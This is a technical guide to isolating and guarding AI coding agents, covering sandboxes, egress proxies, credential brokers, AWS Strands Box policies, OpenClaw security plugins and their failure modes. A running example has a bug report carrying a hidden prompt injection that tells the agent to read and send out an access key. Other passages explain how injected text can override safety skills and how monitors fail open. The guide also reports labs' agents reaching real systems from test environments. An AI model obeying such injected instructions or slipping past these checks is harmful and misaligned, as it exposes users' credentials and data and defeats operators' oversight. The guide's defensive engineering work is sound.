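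A container gives a program its own file system and list of processes but shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let the program escape. OpenClaw can run an agent's tools in containers that have no network access by default. Containers start quickly, but someone has to put every tool the agent needs inside them. In OpenClaw, a set-up command that installs software needs network access, a writable file system and administrator rights, so the operator may have to loosen the container's restrictions before the agent starts work.

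Google's gVisor places a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. This kernel handles most of the container's requests itself, which leaves a hostile program fewer ways to reach a flaw in the host's kernel. Programs that make many of these requests run more slowly, and a few that rely on unusual ones don't run at all. Modal, which rents out sandboxes, uses gVisor. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) lists Modal among seven services that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents supports directly.

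A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own complete kernel. Firecracker, AWS's software for running microVMs, can start one in as little as 125 milliseconds, according to AWS. E2B, another of the seven services, uses Firecracker. Docker Sandboxes also puts each agent in a microVM, and it can run on a developer's laptop if the laptop supports virtualisation. Developers whose computer is itself a virtual machine have to turn on nested virtualisation first, according to OSTechNix's tutorial.

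A separate kernel is the strongest of these barriers, but it may not be the first priority. NVIDIA's AI Red Team recommends one in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, but its three mandatory controls are limits on egress, a ban on writing outside the project folder, and a ban on changing configuration files anywhere. This order makes sense for the bug-report example, because that attack needs no kernel flaw if the operator has shared the file containing the key and left the network open.

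### Files, processes and network traffic

Limits on writing disrupt work less than limits on reading. In Codex's default profile for a project, commands can write only inside the project folder and the system's temporary folders, but can read almost anything the user can. OpenAI explains that compilers and build tools depend on files all over the machine, and acknowledges that configuration files containing API keys may stay readable. An operator can make such files unreadable in Codex's settings and still let commands write to the project.

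Some files inside the project need protection too. Codex keeps the `.git` and `.codex` folders read-only because they can hold hooks and settings that take effect outside the sandbox, but this doesn't cover every such file. In an example from OpenAI, an agent alters an installed formatting package, and the developer's editor later runs it outside the sandbox when she saves a file. Version control often ignores the folder with installed packages, so she might never notice the change.

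Limits on processes stop a program from gaining administrator rights, making dangerous kernel requests or starting copies of itself until the machine stalls. They matter most where the agent shares the host's kernel. Docker can loosen these limits because its sandbox runs the agent in a microVM, which has its own kernel. According to Docker's *Security model*, the agent has full control inside the microVM, including administrator rights, and can install anything.

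Egress limits normally work through a proxy, a program that relays the agent's connections and refuses those to hosts that aren't on a list. The kernel or virtual machine has to block every other route, or a program could connect without the proxy. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, Docker blocks ordinary outbound connections (TCP) unless a rule allows the destination, turns off two other kinds of traffic (UDP and ICMP), and applies the same rules to the lookups that turn host names into addresses.

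Deciding which hosts belong on the list is the hard part. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI describes a central policy that allows expected hosts, blocks unwanted ones and asks for approval of unfamiliar ones. NVIDIA's red team says a person should approve each such connection separately, because one approval that covers many later connections is not an adequate control. Separate approvals are safer in theory, but they mean more requests, and people in Anthropic's experiment grew careless about approval requests.

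Putting a host on the list may also give an agent more access than the operator expects. GitLab points out that an agent that takes over a permitted service gains access to everything that service can reach.

### How an agent uses a key it never holds

A sandbox doesn't protect API keys stored in its environment variables, because any command run inside it can print them. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes this problem in Hermes, the company's own agent, whose Docker sandbox normally holds the user's real API keys.

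A credential broker keeps the keys outside. It works roughly like this:

1. The operator gives the real key to the broker, which runs outside the sandbox, and names the host the key is for.
2. The agent receives a placeholder, a string that is useless anywhere else.
3. The agent makes a request with the placeholder in it, as if it were the key.
4. The sandbox sends the request to the broker, which decrypts it and checks the destination.
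5. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

The broker has to decrypt the request because web traffic is normally encrypted from end to end. Programs in the sandbox therefore have to accept the broker's certificate, and the broker can read everything it relays. *Boundary secret injection*, the documentation of a small agent project called dvergr, describes a useful last step in which its broker also removes the real key from the response, in case the service repeats it.

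A simpler arrangement is to run the harness, which holds the keys, separately from the commands. OpenAI's toolkit does this, and so do Willison's prototypes, in which the agent runs normally on a Mac and sends its commands to a Linux sandbox. Willison prefers this to running the whole agent inside the sandbox because it prevents the agent from altering itself and makes the boundary easier to audit. Commands sometimes need keys too, so his proxy also replaces credentials.

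Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) discusses another option, in which the agent exchanges proof of its identity for a token that expires quickly. A stolen token is therefore of little use. However, many services don't accept this kind of proof, whereas a broker works with any service that takes an ordinary key.

A broker prevents theft of the key but not misuse of it. dvergr's developers acknowledge that the agent can still use the key with the service it belongs to. If a hidden instruction tells the agent to delete every open report, and the developer's token permits that, the broker will attach the token to the request. Narrower token permissions would prevent this.

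### A profile for the bug-report agent

Suppose the developer runs her whole agent in a sandbox. It may write only to her project folder, can't read stored keys, and can reach three hosts: the model provider, the bug tracker and a site for downloading packages. In no particular product's syntax, her profile might be:

```
files:
    write:  ~/work/invoice-app
    read:   ~/work/invoice-app, system programs and libraries
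    deny:   ~/.ssh, ~/.aws, any file named .env
network:
    allow:  model.example, tracker.example, packages.example
    deny:   everything else
credentials:
    model.example:    broker adds the model key
    tracker.example:  broker adds the developer's token
```

Suppose every filter misses the hidden passage and the model obeys it:

| What the agent tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Fetch the open bug reports | Allowed, and the hidden passage reaches the model |
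| Read the access key in `~/.aws` | The kernel refuses |
| Send a project file to the outside address | The proxy refuses |
| Read the project's source code | Allowed |
| Post that source code as a comment on the tracker | Allowed, and the broker adds the token |

The profile prevents the harm the attacker asked for, because the agent can't read the key and the address isn't on the list. It would also stop the agent from deleting the developer's other projects by mistake. But the agent can still copy anything it can read into a comment, and anyone can read comments on a public tracker. It could leak a key this way if someone had pasted one into a project file that the `deny` line doesn't name.

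It makes sense to permit the tracker, since the agent can't do its job without it. But NVIDIA warns that the agent could send files, credentials or the conversation history to any permitted host. The package site may accept uploads as well as downloads. The model provider already receives everything the agent reads, as part of the prompt.

The developer could close the route through comments by giving the broker a token that can only read reports, so that the tracker itself would refuse the comment. A proxy that decrypts traffic could also allow downloads from the package site and refuse uploads, but one that checks only the host name can't tell them apart. Claude Code's proxy checks only the host name, according to Constructured's *Your Box and Your Trust Model*, a software team's notes on its own set-up. The notes single out github.com as a problem, presumably because millions of strangers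 have pages and projects under that one name.

### Strands Box

AWS released Strands Box in October 2026 to control what an agent does with the access it has, which an ordinary sandbox doesn't do. Box combines Seatbelt with a set of written rules, and it can run Claude Code and Codex as well as AWS's own agent. Marc Brooker of AWS had set out the idea for cloud agents in January, arguing for a sealed environment with a single opening where the operator both supplies the tools and enforces the policy (Brooker, 2026).

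In Box, the agent's actions pass through four checkpoints:

- **A shell interpreter** runs its shell commands.
- **A Python interpreter** runs its Python code.
- **A broker for MCP servers** relays its tool calls.
- **A network gateway** relays its web traffic.

A shared policy engine makes the decision at each checkpoint. The engine's rules are written in Dogwood, a policy language that AWS made open source in 2026. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes Dogwood's basic logic, in which a request goes ahead only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it.

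All four checkpoints record events in one history, and a rule can refer to any event in it. For example, a rule can block web requests after the agent has read a folder of customer data, whether the agent used a shell command or a Python script to read it. Rules can also limit how often an agent does something. In AWS's demonstration, an agent may post to Slack three times in ten minutes. A fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can wait instead of trying something else.

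Strands Agents' *The Strands toolkit* includes a sample rule that blocks `git push`, the command that uploads code to a shared repository, unless the project's tests passed within the last hour. The agent could still pass the tests, change the code and push the untested version within the hour. A stricter rule would also check for edits made after the tests.

Rules that depend on past events have drawbacks that simpler rules don't. InfoQ (2026) reports that the engine has to store those events and may take longer to decide as the record grows. Such rules are also harder to enforce when actions run at the same time. If a rule caps payments at $100 a day and the agent requests two $60 payments at once, an engine might approve each before recording the other. Dogwood builds on Cedar, an older AWS language, but InfoQ notes that the tools for proving properties of Cedar policies don't work on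 conditions about past events.

Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes Greenlight, a companion service to Box. Greenlight has a language model draft policies from a company's documents and logs, uses mathematical logic to flag conflicting rules, and can send the approved policies to Box. Before accepting a new rule, teams can see which past calls it would have blocked. This preview is valuable for rules of any kind, but the proofs may not extend to the history rules that make Box unusual.

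Box has a credential broker in its network gateway. The agent holds placeholders for the keys the operator has configured, and the gateway swaps in the real ones and signs requests to AWS.

Access to files that the operator grants directly is neither recorded in the history nor checked against the rules. If the operator grants the customer-data folder this way, the rule against later web requests never takes effect. According to Help Net Security, the remedy is to leave such a folder off the list of direct grants, so the agent must reach it through one of the interpreters.

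AWS also concedes a more basic weakness, which is that Box has a larger trusted computing base than a plain sandbox. AI Engineer defines this base as every component that has to work correctly for the policy to hold, and Box's includes two interpreters and software that intercepts several protocols. Brooker says that more code means more chances for bugs, and that a bug here could let an action bypass the policy. AWS wrote the code in Rust, a language that rules out many common memory errors, and tested it with large numbers of malformed inputs. The operator gets much more expressive rules but has to rely on newer and more complicated code, so it makes sense to keep the most sensitive files out of the sandbox altogether.

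Strands Shell, an AWS tool, is separate from Box but also checks an agent's use of files, networks and credentials. It runs in the same process as the developer's code. Strands Agents' *Strands Shell Security Model* warns that Shell is not a hardened sandbox.

### The defaults compared

Most people will run whatever their sandbox does by default, so the defaults matter about as much as the isolation method:

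| Product | What it isolates | Default file access | Default network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox | Shell commands, through Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Writes only in the working folder and configured paths | Permitted domains only |
| Codex's sandbox | Shell commands, through the operating system's own rules | Writes in the project and temporary folders; reads almost everywhere | None |
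| Docker Sandboxes | The whole agent, in a microVM | The current folder, unless the user shares others | None without a rule |
| OpenShell | The whole agent, through Landlock, seccomp and a proxy | Paths named in the policy | None without a rule |
| NemoClaw | The whole agent, through OpenShell | Set by its OpenShell policy | Hosts in a baseline policy |

Isolating an agent's shell commands doesn't isolate its other tools. With Codex's defaults, a shell command could read the developer's access key but couldn't send it anywhere. Once read, though, the key would be in the conversation, and tools from MCP servers run outside the Codex sandbox. If the agent had a tool for posting comments on the tracker, it could send the key that way. Docker's default, which isolates the whole agent, would have kept the key out of reach unless it was in the project folder.

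Codex has two other built-in profiles, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. One makes commands read-only, which would be enough for summarising bug reports, and the other removes all local restrictions. A company can block the latter in settings that employees can't change, as OpenAI does for its own staff.

Docker Sandboxes offers the cleanest separation of the five, but it is still changing. According to a University of Cambridge guide to running Claude Code in it, users should not build team processes on it yet and should expect to redo the set-up at least once. In the guide's tutorial, the reader watches the sandbox block a request, then permits the domains the work needs. The first hour with any strict egress policy is likely to be similar.

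In NVIDIA's OpenShell, a supervisor program inside each sandbox starts the agent as a restricted process and enforces a written policy on it. The operator can attach or remove credentials and change the network rules while the agent works, for example to let it reach another host. But the operator has to recreate the sandbox to change the limits on files and processes, for example to give the agent access to more of the disk.

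NemoClaw packages OpenShell with a ready-made policy for agents such as OpenClaw, so users don't have to write one from scratch. NVIDIA recommends approving an unusual connection once rather than permanently adding its host to the baseline policy. Operators can also connect OpenClaw to OpenShell without NemoClaw, through a plugin with two modes. The first copies the project into the sandbox before each command and copies the results back afterwards. The second copies the project once and then works only on the sandbox's copy. The first mode is convenient, but it also copies back any harmful changes the agent has made, so the second is better when developers want to inspect the work before it reaches their machines.

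### Checking that the isolation is real

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a July 2026 disclosure by Anthropic each reported that the company's agents had reached real organisations' systems from test environments thought to be isolated. By December, ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* was describing a year of repeated incidents with "rogue agents". Laboratories with specialist security staff were wrong about what their agents could reach, so an operator who has copied a sandbox profile from a tutorial can certainly be wrong too.

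A sandbox can fail to start without anyone noticing. GitLab runs its coding agents inside Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, which blocks reads of stored login keys and checks each network request against a list. By default, if the machine lacks the privileges the sandbox needs, the agent runs without it and the network rules don't apply. The only sign is a warning in the job's log.

GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes the job fail instead, and a group's owner can impose it on every project. The setting still has a gap because it relies on finding the sandbox program in the job, and projects that supply their own container image or set-up script control which program it finds.

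Since the settings file isn't evidence of isolation, an operator has to try forbidden actions from inside the sandbox, such as reading a dummy key and contacting a host that isn't on the allowlist, and confirm that they fail. Apache Magpie, an Apache Software Foundation project, includes a check of this kind in its instructions for Claude Code. It also adds a status line that shows when a session has no sandbox, since passing the check once doesn't prove that the sandbox started in later sessions.

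## Security plugins for OpenClaw compared

OpenClaw has many security plugins, which makes it a good case for comparing ways to protect one harness. Some check tool calls or filter text, like plugins for other harnesses. Others do things few other kinds of tool attempt, such as repairing unsafe settings and detecting changes to the files that define the agent's behaviour. Most of the information about these plugins comes from their makers, and the broadest comparison comes from the developers of a competing system.

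Similar names make it easy to install the wrong product. Adversa AI's *SECURECLAW* describes an add-on for OpenClaw, but another *SecureClaw*, from Predicate Systems, is a modified version of OpenClaw. Knostic and UPX each make a plugin called OpenClaw Shield, and CoChat once used almost the same name for its settings checker, now called Carapace. Capsule Security and a ClawHub user called victorqr each publish a ClawGuard, and another user, stanxy, publishes a Clawguard skill. Operators should check the full package name before installing. For example, Knostic's is `@knostic/openclaw-shield`, whereas Adversa AI's install command uses only `secureclaw`.

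### Plugins that check text and actions

DefenseClaw, whose page lists no company behind it, sends the agent's traffic to a separate inspector. It replaces the functions OpenClaw uses for web requests, so that calls to more than 15 model providers pass through a filtering proxy. It also sends every tool call to the inspector, which looks for secrets, dangerous commands, sensitive file paths, signs of contact with an attacker's server, tampering with the agent's instruction files, and attempts to exploit trust.

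In the bug-report example, the proxy would receive the hidden passage with the next model call, and the inspector would receive the request to read the access key. By default, neither would stop anything, because DefenseClaw starts in a mode that only logs. Starting with logs is a sensible way to find false alarms, but the operator has to change `mode` from `observe` to `action` before DefenseClaw blocks threats.

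DefenseClaw also needs its own gateway running. The plugin checks the gateway every 60 seconds and warns if it is down, so an outage could go unnoticed for up to a minute. Replacing the web functions covers only the routes that the plugin's developers thought of. For example, Amazon's Bedrock software normally uses a newer web protocol that would bypass the proxy, so the plugin makes it use an older one.

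Capsule Security's ClawGuard uses a language model to judge tool calls. According to ClawHub's *ClawGuard* (2026), it sends each proposed call, with some of the surrounding context, to the model the user has already set up for OpenClaw. It can block calls that the model rates as high or critical risk, or just log them.

OpenGuardrails makes the plugin MoltGuard. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists its functions as scanning, monitoring and defence against prompt injection. *Antivirus* (ClawHub, 2026), a review of a skill that installs MoltGuard, adds that the plugin stores an API key on the user's machine and may contact OpenGuardrails' public server or one that a company runs itself.

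Knostic's OpenClaw Shield has five layers: safety rules in the prompt, a scanner that redacts secrets and personal data from tool results, a blocker for dangerous tool calls, a log of incoming messages, and a tool that the agent must call for permission before it runs a command or reads a file. Goldberg's *Building openclaw-shield* reports that the blocker did nothing in the published version of OpenClaw that Knostic tested, 2026.1.30, because that version defined 14 hooks but called only three, and the hook for blocking tool calls was not one of them. Goldberg's *Prevent Destructive OpenClaw Commands* lists the blocker among the plugin's protections without any caveat.

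The other layers had problems too. With only the safety rules in the prompt, the agent still ran a delete command when a user asked. The scanner removed secrets from the saved conversation, but the model had already received them and could repeat them in its next reply. The permission tool worked better in Knostic's demonstration, where the agent asked to delete a file, was refused and left the file alone. However, the agent calls this tool only because its instructions tell it to, and Goldberg concedes that a hostile prompt could in theory get around it.

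OpenClaw's current documentation describes a working hook for blocking tool calls, so the blocker may now work. But Goldberg warned that OpenClaw changes so often that the plugin would stay effective for only days unless it was updated too. It would be prudent to test the plugin after every OpenClaw update with a harmless command that it is supposed to block.

The antivirus company Bitdefender released AI Guardian as a free macOS beta on September 30, 2026. It runs as a separate program and connects to Claude Code and OpenClaw. It sets a baseline of permitted tools, files and actions, compares each attempted action with it, and allows, flags or blocks the action. It also checks MCP tools and skills before the agent uses them. Bitdefender plans versions for other operating systems but has given no dates, according to FutureFive's *Bitdefender launches AI Guardian beta for Mac agents* (2026).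 Avast already offers similar protection for OpenClaw, Claude Code and Cursor on Windows and Mac.

Bitdefender promotes AI Guardian by citing research in which attacks through poisoned tools succeeded 36.5% of the time across 20 agents. This result suggests that agents need protection, but it isn't evidence that AI Guardian protects them.

### Auditing and repairing settings

OpenClaw's gateway is the long-running process that receives messages and runs the agent. It is not an MCP gateway. If the owner lets it accept connections from other machines without a password, a stranger can give the agent orders directly, without prompt injection. A filter or tool-call check may then treat those orders as the owner's.

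A settings audit looks for mistakes of this kind. It reads OpenClaw's settings file, compares it with a list of rules and reports each problem with a suggested repair. CoChat's *Carapace For OpenClaw* describes 24 such rules, including these:

| Finding | Why it matters | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway has no authentication | Anyone who can connect can use the agent | The user has to set a strong token by hand |
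| The sandbox is off | Commands run directly on the user's machine | Automatic: turn on sandboxing for all but the main session |
| The agent can change its own settings | A planted instruction could undo every other repair | Automatic: deny the agent the tool that does this |
| File tools can reach the whole disk | The agent can open OpenClaw's stored credentials | Automatic: limit the tools to the workspace |

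Carapace can automatically repair six of its eight critical findings, and the other two concern missing authentication. The sandbox repair is incomplete for someone like the developer in the bug-report example, because an owner normally talks to the agent in the main session. She might do better with `coding_safe`, one of Carapace's ready-made profiles, which keeps commands and file tools but confines them to the workspace and turns on approvals for commands. Carapace also checks the installed version of OpenClaw against a list of more than 80 published vulnerabilities.

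SecureClaw does a similar audit. Adversa AI's launch announcement in February mentioned 51 checks, and Help Net Security's *SecureClaw* reported 55 three days later. Its hardening command can restrict the gateway to connections from the same machine and tighten the permissions on files that hold keys. Adversa AI says the command makes a backup before every change, which is useful because hardening can break a working set-up. For example, restricting the gateway would cut off any other computer the owner uses to reach the agent.

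Both tools summarize the audit in a score out of 100, but these scores deserve little weight. Carapace subtracts 25 points for a critical finding, 10 for a high one, 5 for a medium one and 2 for a low one. Its sample report has four critical findings, two high and two medium, so the deductions should total 130 points, yet the report shows a score of 30. The list of findings is more useful. Like a scan, an audit has to be run again after each change or update.

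### Fingerprints of the agent's instructions

OpenClaw reloads files such as `SOUL.md` and `AGENTS.md` at every start, so a sentence planted in one of them persists across restarts. SecureClaw monitors five of these files with SHA-256 hashes, which are short strings computed from a file's whole contents. In practice, any edit to a file changes its hash. SecureClaw stores each file's hash while the file is in a good state, recomputes it later and warns the user if it differs.

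It is unclear how quickly the warning comes. Adversa AI says the check runs every 12 hours but also that users will know about tampering "within minutes". With 12-hour checks, a change made at a random time would go unnoticed for six hours on average. The company has also mentioned background monitors that detect tampering in real time, which might explain the shorter figure.

A changed hash shows that the file changed, but not whether the change was harmful. OpenClaw agents can legitimately update their own instructions, so the owner has to read the changes. The tool won't warn about a planted sentence that was already in the file when it stored the hash. The hashes also have to be stored where the agent can't write. The method doesn't help with memory files, which are supposed to change all the time.

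Scanning the files for suspicious wording can catch some of what hashes miss. Adversa AI's *SecureClaw 2.1.0* lists a check for injected text in the files and a rule telling the agent not to copy untrusted content into them. The check has the usual weaknesses of a text filter, and the rule works only if the model follows it.

### ClawKeeper's skill, plugin and watcher

ClawKeeper is an open-source system from researchers in Beijing that protects OpenClaw in three ways. A skill gives the agent written safety rules. A plugin audits and hardens the settings, stores hashes of the main configuration files, logs the agent's activity and scans the logs for signs of attack. A separate OpenClaw agent, called a watcher, supervises the first one and does nothing else.

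Liu and colleagues rate the three forms as follows:

| | Skill | Plugin | Watcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Low | Medium | High |
| Compatibility with other harnesses | Medium | Low | High |
| Ease of changing the rules | High | Low | High |
| Running cost | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Difficulty of installation | Low | Medium | High |

A skill is easy to install and edit, but its rules take up space in the prompt, and the model may ignore them. Adversa AI's co-founder told Help Net Security that a skill alone is inadequate because an injected instruction can tell the agent to disregard it. A plugin avoids that problem and adds little overhead, but it recognises only the dangers its developers wrote rules for and works only with OpenClaw.

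The watcher receives a live stream of the agent's messages and tool calls and can make the agent pause until the user confirms. In one demonstration, the watcher paused the agent before it ran a dangerous command disguised by encoding. Liu and colleagues argue that separating the two jobs lets the agent concentrate on its task and the watcher on safety. A hostile instruction to the agent also can't uninstall the watcher. However, running both on a single machine takes about as much computing power as running OpenClaw twice. A company can instead put one watcher on a server to supervise many agents, but then every session's contents go to that server.

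The case for a separate supervisor is reasonable, but the ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements. The low rating for ease of changing a plugin's rules fits ClawKeeper's own plugin better than plugins in general. Capsule's ClawGuard and DefenseClaw are plugins too, and they consult a model or an outside inspector. The watcher is less independent than it sounds. It relies on the agent it supervises to pause, and it gets its information from plugins inside that agent, so it receives nothing to evaluate if those plugins fail. The watcher is also a language model reading the same conversation, so a planted instruction might mislead it too.

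### The test of ClawKeeper and its rivals

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues tested ClawKeeper and seven other tools on 140 attacks, with 10 simple and 10 complex attacks in each of seven categories. They ran each tool on a clean installation of OpenClaw with the language model GLM-5. Two people then read the record of each run and counted it as a success if the tool had detected and blocked the threat without disrupting legitimate functions.

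| Attack category | Rivals tested | Stopped by rivals | Stopped by ClawKeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 3 | 45–65% | 90% |
| Leaks of credentials and personal data | 3 | 50–70% | 85% |
| Actions beyond the agent's permissions | 2 | 55–60% | 85% |
| Dangerous commands | 1 | 45% | 90% |
| Tampering with configuration files | 2 | 60–65% | 90% |
| Unsafe settings and known vulnerabilities | 3 | 50–65% | 85% |
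| Malicious skills | 2 | 45–60% | 90% |

ClawKeeper stopped 123 of the 140 attacks. No rival had scores in more than three categories. SecureClaw stopped between 50% and 65% of attacks in three categories, OpenGuardrails stopped 55% and 60% in two, and Knostic's OpenClaw Shield stopped 55% in one. The test didn't include DefenseClaw, ClawGuard or AI Guardian, which appeared months later.

Each category has 20 attacks, so each attack changes a score by five percentage points. For leaks, ClawKeeper stopped 17 attacks (85%) and the best rival stopped 14 (70%). The 95% confidence intervals are about 64% to 95% for ClawKeeper and 48% to 85% for the rival, so chance could explain the gap. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap on dangerous commands, where ClawKeeper stopped 18 attacks and its only rival stopped nine.

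The claim about coverage is less well supported than the scores. Liu and colleagues decided which categories each rival supported and left the rest blank. They scored OpenClaw Shield only on actions beyond the agent's permissions, although Knostic advertises it mainly for blocking destructive commands and preventing leaks. They gave SecureClaw no score for malicious skills, although Adversa AI says it scans for them. Some of those functions may not have worked, as Knostic's own experience suggests, but running every tool on all 140 attacks would have shown whether they did.

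The researchers also built both the winning system, ClawKeeper, and the test, so the attacks may unintentionally suit its design. They give no results for OpenClaw without protection. GLM-5 might refuse some requests by itself, such as one to send away a private key, and every tool would get credit for those refusals. The main comparison also doesn't separate ClawKeeper's three parts, so it can't show whether the watcher helps enough to justify running a second agent. In a separate experiment, the watcher alone stopped about 90% of attacks at first and about 95% after it had processed 100 cases.

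The largest omission is a test on ordinary, harmless tasks. The people who read the records looked for disruption during attacks, but this doesn't give a false positive rate. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a user asked the agent to deploy software in several steps, and the watcher interrupted because the agent had made too many tool calls in one turn. The paper presents this as a success, but a developer who had asked for that work might call it a false alarm. Without a measured false positive rate, the claim that a watcher resolves the conflict between safety and usefulness is unsupported.

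### Risks that the plugins add

ClawHub's published reviews describe fairly concretely the risks of giving a security plugin wide access. The reviewing model inspects the files and, at least in the Capsule review, runs nothing, so its findings are evidence of what a plugin can do, but not evidence that it has harmed anyone.

ClawHub's *DefenseClaw Security* found that the plugin does what it claims but may see prompts, replies, tool calls and possibly the user's model provider credentials. ClawHub's *SecureClaw* (2026) rated Adversa AI's skill suspicious, mainly because it changes the agent's instruction and configuration files and the changes remain after the user uninstalls it. SecureClaw needs to edit those files to work, so the rating doesn't imply bad intent, but users who remove the skill should check the files afterwards.

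Some plugins send private data to a model provider. Capsule's ClawGuard passes context to the user's provider. According to ClawHub, OpenClaw Guardian does the same, using model keys it finds in OpenClaw's settings. If the agent already uses that provider, this adds cost and more copies of the data but no new recipient. If the user has several providers, or runs the main model locally for privacy, the plugin could send the conversation to a company that would otherwise never receive it.

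UPX's Shield sends records of the agent's activity to UPX's servers for analysis. UPX says the plugin first replaces secrets, user names and file paths with tokens, but UPX would still receive any secret in those records that the plugin failed to recognise. AI Guardian analyses prompts on the user's computer but sends some checks, such as the reputation of a web address, to Bitdefender's cloud. Local processing reduces the risk of exposing private information, though a web address can contain some.

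A plugin can also offer less protection than its name suggests. ClawHub's *ClawGuard* (2026), a review of victorqr's plugin, warns that the plugin's list of approved domains may not apply to one of OpenClaw's web tools, so the agent could visit any address without approval. An agent that can change its own plugins or settings may be able to remove its protection, so only the operator should have those permissions.

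Finally, plugins differ in what happens when they fail. ClawHub's *Clawguard Skill* (2026) found that stanxy's tool, which checks outgoing data for leaks, lets calls through if its service fails, and advises users to consider changing the `blockOnError` setting. A similar setting in SecureClaw 2.1.0 can block everything, switch to a safe mode or allow only reading. The read-only mode would be reasonable for an agent that summarises bug reports, but if the agent can still read an access key, it needs another control to stop it from sending the key out.

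## How the tools are configured and tested

The developer's security plugin won't stop her access key from leaving her machine if it only logs what it finds, or if it fails and lets every call through. Operators face the same few choices with most tools, and the default settings of many put keeping the agent running first.

### Placement, mode and strictness

Datadog's AI Guard can check an agent at four points. Matsuzaki suggests that teams new to it start by checking tool results and the final answer, then add checks on the user's prompt and tool calls if the risk justifies the delay. This order suits an agent that mainly answers questions. Teams using a coding agent should probably add the check before each tool call earlier, because a command can leak a key before there is a final answer to inspect.

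The next choice is whether the tool blocks what it detects or only logs it. In Matsuzaki's trial, where blocking was off, the agent included the dummy secret in its reply even though Amazon's filter had detected it. A logging period needs an end date, because a plugin left in log-only mode looks much the same as one that blocks.

Tools that score text or actions also need a threshold. AI Guard's runs from 0 (strictest) to 1 (most lenient), and Matsuzaki used 0.85. Claude Code's auto mode shows how many false alarms a strict setting can cause. Its fast first check, which Anthropic tuned to block when in doubt, wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real overeager ones. A slower second check then reviews the flagged actions, and the full system wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions but misses 17% of overeager ones. An operator guarding a live database might prefer the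 first check's results because it misses fewer overeager actions.

A policy also needs a default for cases that no rule covers. Network policies usually deny these cases because an agent needs to reach few hosts, while shell command policies more often allow them because an agent needs to run many commands.

According to Docker, developers set the rules for their own sandboxes unless an administrator moves control to the organisation. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes a flexible mode for its coding agents, in which a project can add permitted domains to the administrator's list, and a strict mode, in which a project can only tighten the administrator's policy. Strict mode is safer for agents because an agent that can edit a project's files may be able to edit the project's policy.

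Finally, the log has to record enough to explain a decision. Docker's system records the user, time, session and rule that applied, according to Collabnix, a site for Docker users that hosts a workshop on these controls.

### Failing open or closed

A check fails open if the action goes ahead when the check can't run, and fails closed if the action stops. The defaults vary, even within one product:

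| Tool | Default | If the check can't run or no rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox | Off | Commands run without a sandbox |
| Claude Code's auto mode | On in new interactive sessions | Claude Code denies an action that has no verdict |
| GitLab's remote sandbox | On if the container image and the machine support it | The job runs without a sandbox and logs a warning |
| Docker Sandboxes | On, with a starting list of permitted hosts | Docker blocks hosts that aren't on the list |
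| NemoClaw | "Balanced" policy, which permits GitHub and several package sites | OpenShell asks the operator about an unlisted host |

The entries for Claude Code come from Anthropic's documentation on sandboxing and permission modes. Those for NemoClaw come from NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?*, last updated in April 2026. Docker's initial list of allowed domains is broader than "deny by default" suggests. Docker warns that rules such as `*.googleapis.com` cover many services besides AI models, and advises users to list the active rules with `sbx policy ls` and remove those they don't need.

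GitLab explains that its fallback keeps jobs running on machines that can't create a sandbox. This helps because a check that fails closed can stop every agent in a company when one service goes down. But the operator loses a protection without choosing to. A reasonable compromise is to fail closed for anything that limits access or sends data out, and to fail open only where someone can easily undo the result.

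In Claude Code, a hook script blocks an action by exiting with code 2. Anthropic classes other error codes as non-blocking, so a script that crashes usually lets the call through. Since version 2.1.295, the operator can set `onFailure` to `block` to prevent this.

That setting doesn't catch every failure. Anthropic's example script for blocking `rm -rf` uses a small program called `jq` to extract the command. If `jq` is missing, the script searches an empty string, finds nothing dangerous and exits with a success code.

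### What people approve

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In auto mode, it reads and edits files inside the project without asking, and a classifier reviews riskier actions. It still asks the user if an `ask` rule covers the action, or after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If a scripted run reaches either limit, the run ends because there is no user to ask.

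A beta feature in GitLab lets a project's owner set each tool to "always allow", "always ask" or "always deny". The agent can't see denied tools.

The request may not give the user enough information to make a good decision. For a shell command, the user sees the command's text, and the title includes "unsandboxed" if the command would run outside the sandbox. But if the command runs a script, the text doesn't show what the script does.

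An approval can also cover more than the user realises. According to Anthropic, answering "Yes" to a request for a new host permits that host for the rest of the session. NemoClaw's approvals also last for the session, although NVIDIA's own red team advises against this. In Claude Code, a rule that allows `curl` also approves rerunning it outside the sandbox after the sandbox blocks it, unless the operator has turned off such retries.

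Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of permission requests, compared with 93% in its first account of auto mode, but neither figure shows how many people read the requests. Two other figures in the August data are better evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they do reject some proposals. Part of that gap may exist because plans are more open to disagreement than routine commands. The data also show that 62% of users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

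Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused few of the dangerous commands, and caught only six that auto mode had missed. Requiring both a tester and auto mode to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because a model graded the sessions and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

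These results favour asking for approval rarely, before irreversible actions, and showing the content as well as the command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### One combined deployment

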